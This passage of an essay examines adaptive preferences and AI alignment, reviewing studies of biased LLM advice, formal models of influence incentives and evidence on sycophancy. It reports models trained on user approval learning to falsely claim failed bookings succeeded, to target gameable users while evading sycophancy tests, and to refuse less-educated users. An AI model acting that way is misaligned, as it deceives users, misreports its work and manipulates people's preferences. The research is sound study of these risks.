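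But a designer could explain anyone's behaviour this way. A designer who pities the man in case B could attribute to him a hidden desire for treatment and a planner that suppresses it. His behaviour doesn't favour that description over the obvious one, and neither does hers in case A. To accept the description in case A and reject it in case B, the designer needs a reason from outside the record of choices, such as Khader's conditions or the man's own account of his life. A designer who relies on such a reason is no longer just inferring people's preferences from their choices.

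### Sharing out a scarce good

When a system serves several people, one person's lowered wants become somebody else's gain. Suppose an allocator has 100 hours of tutoring to divide between two students, and that h hours are worth w × ln(h) to a student. The weight w stands for how much the student wants tutoring, and the logarithm means that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The allocator maximises

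w₁ ln(h₁) + w₂ ln(h₂), where h₁ + h₂ = 100

One more hour is worth w/h to a student with weight w who already has h hours. At the best division this value is equal for both students, since otherwise moving time from one to the other would raise the total. Each student's share of the hours therefore equals their share of the weights. If both weights are 1, each student gets 50 hours.

Now suppose one student has learned to expect little help, and her weight adapts down to 1/3. The weights add up to 4/3, so the other student gets 75 hours and she gets 25. If her weight fell to 1/9, she would get 10.

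She might still like more hours, but she is less likely to ask for them. Falling from 50 hours to 25 lowers her utility by w × ln(2), which is 0.69 at her old weight and 0.23 at her new one. If the effort and embarrassment of complaining lower it by 0.3, she would have complained at her old weight but won't now. The other student has no reason to complain either. The new division is the best one by the allocator's measure, so its score would not show a problem.

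A designer might try to prevent this by making everyone's weights add up to the same total. That would restore the even split if tutoring were the only good, but not if there were a second one. Suppose the system also hands out school meals and values them in the same way. One student puts half of his weight on each good. The other has given up on tutoring, so she puts a quarter of her weight on it and three quarters on meals. She would get a third of the tutoring and 60% of the meals. That trade is fair if she is hungrier than he is, but bad if she asks for food because nobody has ever offered to teach her.

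A low weight can also have innocent causes, since the student may already read well or prefer football. The formula treats all these causes alike, but on Begon's account, if someone came to accept less while lacking a basic opportunity, that acceptance should not decide what she is owed. The philosopher Iason Gabriel includes adaptation in his case against aligning AI with preferences at all.

### Language models that expect less of some users

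The systems in the examples so far learn from a person's own choices. A language model can also guess what someone wants from the kind of person she appears to be. A woman who has never lowered her expectations may then get advice suited to people who have.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested this by asking models for advice on negotiating a job offer. In their larger experiment, they sent 80,000 queries to four models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama families. The imaginary candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and only their first names and pronouns indicated whether they were men or women. On average, the models advised men to ask for $5,820 more than women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so Born and colleagues put more weight on its consistent direction than on the average.

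The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. They tended to put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. In an earlier experiment of 6,000 queries with open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (a rank correlation of 0.71 in size, where 1 is a perfect match).

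Born and colleagues argue that even if the models are right that women on average care more about flexible hours, applying that average to these candidates would be discrimination, because the candidates had revealed nothing about their own preferences. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare shape what women prefer, so a system that learns the historical pattern may reinforce the conditions behind it. They cite evidence that the gap between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms narrows when people are reminded of the long-term cost in pay. If that is right, some women who ask for flexibility are like the woman who fears punishment, because their choices partly reflect penalties that other people set.

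Born and colleagues did not test whether anyone follows the advice. If women did come to want less as a result, a measure of satisfied preferences would not detect the harm. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that such a measure can't distinguish respecting people's agency from shaping what they want.

The pattern in salary advice extends beyond gender. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four older models what opening salary a user should request, repeating each question 30 times. They varied the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and 111 of the 400 comparisons between groups (27.8%) showed a significant difference. They then combined the traits that had received the highest and lowest figures. The models suggested significantly higher salaries for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests, though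 a large gap was likely because the researchers had chosen these traits for their extreme results.

Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no bias when they told models to answer exam questions *as* a woman, a migrant and so on. Only 2 of 720 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A model can therefore look fair on a test of knowledge and still give different groups different advice about what to ask for.

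The closest parallel to case A is in teaching. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on the same 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, varying only the description of the student. When the description mentioned a learning disability, the comments used words like "great", "easier" and "shorter" more often, and words like "reasoning" and "analysis" less often. Tan and colleagues call this a pedagogy "of lowered expectations". When the student was described as learning English, the comments focused on spelling and grammar at the expense of argument.

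Tan and colleagues measured the effect by listing the 20 words most typical of the comments for each group and counting how often they appeared. For English learners, the share of such words rose by 78%. Some rise was inevitable because the lists came from the same comments, so the change in content is better evidence than the percentage. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. A student with a learning disability may also need some simplification. But a student who gets praise and spelling corrections for years has little chance to find out that she could have learned to argue, and she may rate the comments highly.

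High ratings like hers could be part of the cause. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models that are now old factual questions, adding a short biography of the user. All three answered less accurately on at least one of two sets of questions when the biography described a user with little education. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers of English almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It wrote in one refusal that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." The biographies were short and rather stereotyped, which may have exaggerated the effect.

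Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a topic probably give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on those ratings could then learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem uneducated. In that case the users' approval would be the source of the problem, since the system would be doing what its training rewarded. The models may instead have learned low expectations from their initial training text, before any training on ratings. Comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings would help decide between these explanations, but none of these four studies did that.

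## Working out whether a system gains by changing what people want

A system that learns from approval can raise its score by giving people more of what they like, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats the second as an open question and compares it to the way culture and propaganda shape what people want so that they comply with existing power structures. Many deformed preferences were formed this way, so a system that did the same would produce more of them.

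The basic assistance game doesn't deal with this problem because it treats the person's payoffs as fixed, so the robot can be wrong about them but cannot change them.

### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single reward function with a family of them. (Russell is one of the co-authors.) They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process:

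⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world, such as everything the man in case D and his chatbot have written so far.
- Θ is the set of conditions the person might be in. Each θ covers whatever affects her judgements, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
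- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to that step.

The important addition is θ′, which allows an action to change the person's preferences as well as the world. Any θ can also be used to score any step, so we can use the man's preferences from before the months of flattery to score what the chatbot does afterward.

Carroll and colleagues argue that somebody still has to decide which preferences to use in scoring each step, even if we try to avoid the extra machinery by treating the person's preferences as one more fact about the world and keeping a single reward function. The obvious choice is the preferences the person holds at that moment, but that choice rewards manipulation.

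To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with one that does nothing. A system influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have with the inactive system. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that does best by that objective influences her.

This definition includes side effects. For example, a system might score best by acting at random and unsettle people's preferences in the process, even though its score doesn't depend on them. Tom Everitt and others use a narrower definition, which depends on whether the system's score would change if it could set the person's preferences directly. Protecting the person requires the wider definition, because an accidental change can harm her as much as one that raises the system's score. The narrower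 one is better for finding out whether the system gains from the change itself.

### Ten steps with the chatbot in case D

Suppose the chatbot deals with the man over ten steps. It can serve him honestly throughout, or it can cultivate a taste for agreement. He finds the flattery irritating at first, but by the second step his preferences have changed, and they stay changed. The scores are invented:

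| What the chatbot does | Score by his original preferences | Score by the cultivated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Honest service, each step | 5 | 1 |
| Cultivation, first step | −1 | 0 |
| Cultivation, each later step | 2 | 8 |

If the preferences he holds at each step do the scoring, cultivation loses a point at the start and then earns 8 nine times:

−1 + (9 × 8) = 71, against 10 × 5 = 50 for honest service

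Honest service wins by 50 to 17 when judged by his original preferences, since cultivation earns −1 + (9 × 2). Cultivation wins by 72 to 10 when judged by the cultivated preferences. The chatbot's behaviour is the same in all three comparisons. Whether it gains by changing him depends on when its scores are collected, so an investigator has to establish that timing first.

Someone could defend the first way of scoring by saying that the man can't have minded the idea of needing flattery very much, or he would have scored the first step far below −1. But for honest service to win, he would have had to score that step below −22 over ten steps and below −292 over a hundred, so his protest would have to grow with the length of the relationship. The man with the cultivated preferences could then exaggerate how much he enjoys the flattery, and the original man would have to protest even more strongly.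 Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the contest never settles.

Adding up scores from different times also assumes that a 5 from the man before the change is worth as much as a 5 from the man after it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons make sense.

A system can gain in other ways than by flattery. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot playing a cooking video game, in which every dish needs three onions but only one plate. The person starts out enjoying plates and not onions, and doing a job makes them like it more. Writing θ for the share of their enjoyment that comes from onions, each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1:

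θ′ = (1 + θ) / 2

Two onions therefore raise θ from 0 to 0.75. Since onions offer three times as many occasions for enjoyment, a robot that maximises the person's enjoyment at each moment can gain by blocking their way to the plates until they give up and carry onions. The robot has then produced an adaptive preference by taking away the option the person wanted.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

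Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The first three have almost the same formula, with H as the number of steps:

- real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- final reward: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The three formulas differ only in which θ they use to score each step. The first uses the current θ, the second uses the last one and the third uses the starting one.

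The table applies all eight to case D, assuming that the man would have kept his original preferences without the chatbot, that honest service does not change them, and that having no chatbot scores 0 by either set of preferences.

| Objective | What does the scoring | Result in case D | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences he holds at each step | Cultivation, 71 to 50 | Rewards any change that pays for itself |
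| Final reward | The preferences he ends up with | Cultivation, 72 to 50 | Ignores what he wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The preferences he started with | Honest service, 50 to 17 | Holds him to them even if he has good reason to change |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences he would have had without the system | Honest service, 50 to 17 | Gives up on helping him develop better ones |
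| Constrained real-time reward | His current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | Honest service | Can leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | His current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Honest service, 5 to −1 | Misses later costs and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Needs a justification from outside the model |
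| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Permits either | Often permits only doing nothing |

Honest service gets 50 rather than 10 under final reward because a man who receives it keeps his original preferences instead of acquiring the cultivated ones, and final reward is calculated from the preferences he has at the end.

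Existing systems roughly match some of these objectives, although the comparison simplifies how developers train them. Maximising a recommender's clicks over a long period resembles maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

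Initial reward doesn't always remove a system's incentive to change what people want. The system is scored by the person's original preferences, so it can't gain by changing the standard, but it can gain by changing how the person behaves. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his original wish does best by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but is anxious and disappointed.

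Initial reward also depends heavily on when the system starts. If a developer had fitted an assistant's reward function before the man in case B became disabled, the assistant might go on suggesting treatments for the rest of his life. If an assistant had learned the preferences of the woman in case C before she trained herself to want little, it would keep tempting her. If the developer of the chatbot in case D retrains it after months of flattery, the man's "initial" preferences are the cultivated ones, and flattery beats honest service by 8 to 1 at every step. Retraining the chatbot again wouldn't help, because the man would give the same answers.

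Natural shifts reward allows a person's preferences to develop somewhat, since it scores each step by the preferences they would have had by then if the system had done nothing. But acting on those preferences can still go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet, although being one would make him miserable. Left alone, he would keep longing to be a poet but never become one. An assistant that acts on this longing pushes him into poetry, where he rates his life at −10 a step and wishes he had never started.

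The constrained objective rules this out by forbidding any preference change that would not have happened without the system. It also rules out much ordinary help. If the chatbot's honest answers gradually taught the man in case D to enjoy criticism, it would have to stop giving honest answers. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only policy this objective allows.

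A preferentist who wants to satisfy informed preferences is using a privileged reward. The designer scores every step by those preferences, whether or not the person ever comes to hold them. This gives the right result in case D if the man would prefer honest answers were he informed. But nobody can collect ratings from the informed version of him, so the designer has to guess what ratings he would give and defend the guess.

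ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without defining it. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every set of preferences the person could come to hold rates the system's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one for which any alternative that scores higher by one set of preferences scores lower by another. Carroll and colleagues worry mainly that ParetoUD is too cautious. In case D it may not be cautious enough, since flattery scores 17 by the original preferences and 72 by the cultivated ones, and doing nothing scores 0. If the man would otherwise have got frank advice from friends, worth 3 a step by his original preferences, flattery would fail, because doing nothing would score 30 by those preferences. The result therefore depends on what would have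 happened without the system, which is often very hard to know.

### How far ahead the system looks

Under real-time reward, cultivation gives the chatbot less reward than honest service on the first step and more on each later step. With n steps to go, cultivation yields a total of −1 + 8(n − 1) and honest service yields 5n. The totals are equal at three steps, and cultivation leads by 23 to 20 at four.

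Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a permanent change between two sets of preferences. If the person's average score per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change will earn more real-time reward once the system plans far enough ahead. In case D the average is 8 with the change and 5 without it, so planning further ahead makes the chatbot's behaviour worse.

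An obvious remedy is to make the system short-sighted, which prevents some kinds of manipulation but not all. A system whose training only ever covers three steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten. But clickbait raises a reader's score now and makes her distrust the site later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Similarly, if the man in case D had enjoyed the first compliment and scored it at 6 instead of −1, a short-sighted chatbot would have flattered him from the start.

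So a designer can't solve the problem just by choosing a time horizon. Someone checking the system should ask whether it benefits from changing what people want immediately or only later, because a shorter horizon helps only when the benefit comes later.

### What protects the man in case D keeps the woman in case A at home

The numbers in the ten-step example also describe case A if leaving the woman at home replaces honest service and sending her to school replaces cultivation. By her present preferences, a step at home is worth 5, the first step at school is worth −1, and each later step at school is worth 2. By the preferences she would have after some schooling, each later step at school is worth 8 and a step at home is worth 1.

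Staying at home scores 50 by her present preferences, and school scores 17. An assistant that follows initial reward will therefore leave her at home. So will one that follows natural shifts reward, if her preferences would have stayed the same without the assistant. ParetoUD also rejects school, because it scores lower by her present preferences than doing nothing, which here means staying at home. Real-time and final reward both favour school, but for the same reason that they favour flattery in case D.

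The constrained objective goes further still, because it forbids an assistant from altering how the woman's preferences develop. Telling her that others her age have taken a place might change what she wants, so the assistant would have to keep quiet about it and could not have the kind of conversation Khader recommends. Carroll and colleagues define "influence" neutrally, but a rule against all influence rules out education as well as manipulation.

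Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two people. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she will have more energy and will want it to nudge her even when she is tired. Most people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Yet the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and scores, so no rule that uses only these can treat them differently.

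One could reply, correctly, that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could ever put everything relevant into the scores. In case A, the model leaves out the most important fact, that the school was closed when the woman formed her preference. Her "original" preferences are only the ones she had when the assistant arrived.

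What would have happened without the assistant is no more neutral, because other people would still have shaped the person's preferences. In *If We Succeed*, Russell suggests that people form preferences partly by absorbing ones that would explain the behaviour of those around them. A girl who grew up in a village where no woman studied could have absorbed a dislike of studying, even if the women there would have loved to study.

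### Judging a change by what the person thinks of it

Philosophers have faced a smaller version of this problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Carroll and colleagues describe two tests for whether a nudge is legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count it as legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge might pass this test only because it manipulated people into approving of it, and suggests requiring their approval both before and after.

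| Test | Case A: school | Case D: flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves afterwards (Paul and Sunstein) | Passes | Passes |
| The person approves before and afterwards (Pettigrew) | Fails | Fails |

Neither test separates the two cases on these numbers. But Pettigrew's test is less strict than it looks, because he distinguishes what people value at a given time from an overall judgement that also gives weight to what they value at other times. The woman might say that she doesn't want to study but would accept a trial term because she could turn out to be glad of it, in which case school would pass. The man in case D would be much less likely to say the same about coming to need flattery.

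Pettigrew has also proposed that people should make choices that will change their values by taking a weighted average over their past, present and future selves. Let w be the weight on the original preferences and 1 − w the weight on the new ones. Honest service in case D then beats cultivation if

50w + 10(1 − w) > 17w + 72(1 − w)

which holds when w is above about 0.65. The same threshold applies to staying at home in case A. A designer who wants school for the woman and honest answers for the man must therefore put less than 65% of the weight on her original preferences and more than 65% on his. The weights record the designer's view of which change is legitimate, and that view needs an argument of its own.

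### Judging a change by how it happened

In *Premise one*, the first essay of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann (2023) claims that human values are malleable. The series argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Safeguards against manipulation tend not to address the second requirement.

For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change in preferences depends on how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow it, stop it or change its course. Suppose a man suspects he is missing something in jazz and listens to it for weeks until he loves it, while a woman comes to love it because her cult drugs its members and pressures them into it. They end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with her case. Someone whose video recommendations gradually made him obsessed with jazz is somewhere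 in between.

This does separate case A from case D. If the woman agrees to a trial term, knows that it may change her mind and can leave whenever she likes, she has a good deal of control over the change. If she were enrolled against her will, she would have very little. The man in case D can close the chatbot at any time, but he has no reason to because he doesn't know what it is doing to him. Ammann's test therefore works better with Colburn's question about hidden influence. We can ask whether the flattery would still have changed the man if the chatbot had told him at the start what it was doing and why.

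The test also applies to the preferences a person starts with. The woman in case A never directed the process that left her not wanting school, and as a girl she couldn't stop it. If a lack of control makes us distrust the man's new preferences, it should make us distrust her old ones too. That removes the main reason for using the preferences the assistant finds on its first day as the standard.

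Legitimacy can't depend only on control, however. A six-year-old directs very little of her own schooling, and most of us don't think that makes it illegitimate. Ammann treats the proposal as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. We also can't require that the person be able to undo the result, because the woman can't easily forget how to read, even though she can leave the class after a month. Ammann's test protects her from being pushed, but if she refuses the trial, the conversation and every other offer, respecting her control means letting the deprivation continue.

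### Holding people to their past preferences

The risk of preventing good changes has received less attention than manipulation, but some researchers have started to model it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people who each have a personal assistant. In a simplified version of their model, V stands for what a person values, M for the assistant's picture of her values, and E for the values that would suit her current circumstances. At each step

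M′ = M + λ(V − M)

V′ = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture at speed λ. Experience pulls the person towards E with strength w, while the assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her with strength α. If E moves by a small amount d at each step, these equations imply that she eventually trails behind it by

(d / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the gap is d/w. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the gap is five times as wide. The assistant has widened it without trying to change her, because she has followed advice that suits the person she used to be.

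In the model, she may not notice this, because how much she uses the assistant depends on how well it matches her present values. If the assistant and her values fall behind together, she goes on trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that updating on new preference data may not be enough, because AI systems can change what words such as "honesty" mean in practice while the data still reflect the old meanings.

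The model shows how a well-matched assistant could slow change in a village where a school has just opened. It is much less useful for deciding which changes are good, because it gives people a higher score the better their values fit their surroundings, and an adaptive preference can fit bad surroundings perfectly. While the school was closed, not wanting to go suited the woman's circumstances best. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social pressures is sometimes morally necessary. But a designer who used their measure in a real assistant would be rewarding it for helping people adapt to whatever they have.

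Faster updating makes an assistant less tied to a person's past preferences, but it can also lead the assistant to track preferences it helped to create. In case D, a chatbot that updates quickly will soon have an accurate picture of a man who wants flattery. The right speed depends on why his preferences changed, which the speed setting doesn't reflect.

### What to check when a system does gain

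An influence incentive doesn't show that a change is illegitimate. If the education programme's assistant is scored on how much students like their classes, it gains by changing the woman's preferences, just as the chatbot gains by changing the man's.

The incentive is still a reason to examine how the change happened more closely, since the system would score well whether or not it had treated the person fairly. The people running the programme should read what the assistant told the woman and check whether it left out anything she would have wanted to know, such as how many students drop out. They should also find out how easily students can leave, and whether those who left still think it was right to ask them. Approval from the women who stayed can't show on its own that the change was legitimate, because they are the ones whose preferences the classes are most likely to have changed.

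## Measuring whether AI systems already change what people want

After months with the chatbot, the man in case D could have changed in several ways. He might believe his business plan is better than it is. He might have left his job because of that belief. He might find it hard to write an email without asking the chatbot first. Or he might prefer flattering answers to frank ones even when he knows which is which.

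Only the last of these is strictly a change of preference. A man who overrates his plan may have the same goal as before, to succeed, and be wrong about how to reach it. Most studies of AI's influence on people have measured beliefs, choices or reliance, so it matters which of these a given result measures.

### Training a model on users' approval

Some of the strongest evidence concerns what systems learn to do rather than what happens to people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the model towards the answers that got approval, collected new conversations, and repeated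 this.

They used four settings, in which simulated users treated the model as a therapist, asked it to book travel, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics. Bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the travel setting, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

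In these first runs every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. When as few as 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from cues in their backgrounds, even when those backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

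Simple arithmetic shows why training would favour this. Suppose encouraging a bad habit gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else. If 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, encouraging everyone scores 20 − 980 = −960, encouraging nobody scores 0, and encouraging only the 20 scores 20. The gain is tiny as a share of the total, but a training process that maximises approval will still move towards encouraging only the gameable users.

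The obvious safeguards worked poorly. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In the travel setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false reports, but the first model then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original model, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

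None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed, because the experiments involved no people. The setting about harmful actions came closest, since simulated users who took the action enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. But the researchers built that enjoyment into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so training could reward the model for finding people who already liked encouragement, but hardly for getting anyone new to like it. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, though they attributed this to unstable training. It is still unknown whether a model that plans further ahead would learn to cultivate preferences, as the theory of influence incentives predicts.

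### One conversation about a quarrel

Experiments with real people have concentrated on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was. When given requests for personal advice, 11 language models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

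These models are now old. Reddit users can also be wrong about how someone should treat their sister, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of model each person got. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales, including how right they had been and whether they should apologise or otherwise try to repair things.

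| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair things | Rated quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first version | +62% | −28% | 9–15% higher across the three experiments |
| Imagined quarrel, second version | +43% | −21% | as above |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +25% | −10% | as above |

All the figures compare people who got the agreeable model or reply with people who got the critical one. In the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable model were also about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

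High ratings and worse outcomes therefore appeared together in a randomised experiment, as the objection predicts. A system that learned from these ratings would learn to agree with people who ought to apologise. At least under the many-person form of the definition, the preferentist can't dismiss the result by saying that people who feel no need to apologise are content, because the friend who never gets an apology has preferences too.

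The harm is clearest in the imagined quarrels, because there was an independent verdict that the author had behaved badly. There was no such verdict in the live chat, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case a model that talked them into apologising would not have helped them.

The critical model was also a harsh comparison. According to the live chat instructions quoted in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Nobody talked to a model that weighed up both sides, so the 25% gap combines the effects of flattery and of being told off, and the experiment can't separate them. Cheng and colleagues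 considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In the live chat, a model instructed to call people's behaviour unacceptable scored only 0.46 points lower for quality on the seven-point scale, so people evidently don't hate disagreement. But training on approval favours whichever answer scores higher, and even a small gap is enough to make a model less critical if it recurs across many conversations.

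These experiments changed a moral belief and an intention that probably followed from it. The wish to use the model again is a preference, but it may not be new. Most people like others to take their side, and one pleasant conversation could reveal that taste without strengthening it. To support case D, researchers would have to show that the taste grows stronger.

The agreeable replies for the imagined quarrels came from a version of GPT-4o released before the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained that it was too flattering. Flattery that people notice and mock may well influence them less than flattery they mistake for a fair opinion.

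### Regret and approval in real conversations

Experiments last minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot every day. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and classify the conversations.

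The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. It might distort their picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each. For example, someone who asks Claude to decide whether her partner is a bad person has handed over a value judgement, even if she would have reached the same verdict alone.

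Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the user sought confirmation of a belief, for instance that relatives and the police were following them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

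Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the potential had turned into something real.

| What happened | Share of conversations | Out of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% | about 720 |
| The user acted against their own values | 0.018% | about 270 |
| The user made a value judgement that was not their own | none detected | 0 |

The second group consisted of people who sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted sending it. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me". These users' preferences seem not to have changed, since they could tell that the message didn't fit them.

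The last row comes closest to measuring a change in what people want, but its empty result is weak evidence that no such change occurred. The method finds this kind of harm only when a user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. A person whose values had shifted would judge the result by her new values and find nothing to complain about, so the more completely a system changed someone, the less likely the method would be to detect it. Distorted beliefs pose the same problem, since most of the users who had adopted them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

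The classification was also fairly rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" as agreeing with both "none" and "moderate".

Reliance is easier to see in a transcript. Among 3,850 conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe for dependency, people often consulted Claude compulsively, and some turned down other help or were distressed about running out of messages. One cluster included people who asked whether to shower or eat first. But a single transcript doesn't show how someone lived before they had an assistant. Some of these people may have become less able to decide for themselves, and others may always have struggled with decisions and finally found help.

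Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline. These conversations also became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to them, because the people who leave feedback may also have changed.

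This evidence links approval to harm less firmly than the quarrel experiments do. The ratings correlate only with the potential for harm, the study didn't randomly assign users to conversations, and people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues mention that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. If so, users had this preference before they used the system.

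Their test of a preference model, a program that developers use to score answers during training, is more worrying for designers. The model's makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on artificial prompts it still sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower. Careful instructions to raters may therefore not be enough to remove the problem.

### What people ask for and what they reward

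People express rather different preferences when they write rules for an AI system than when they rate its answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary model. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. The answers averaged about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views.

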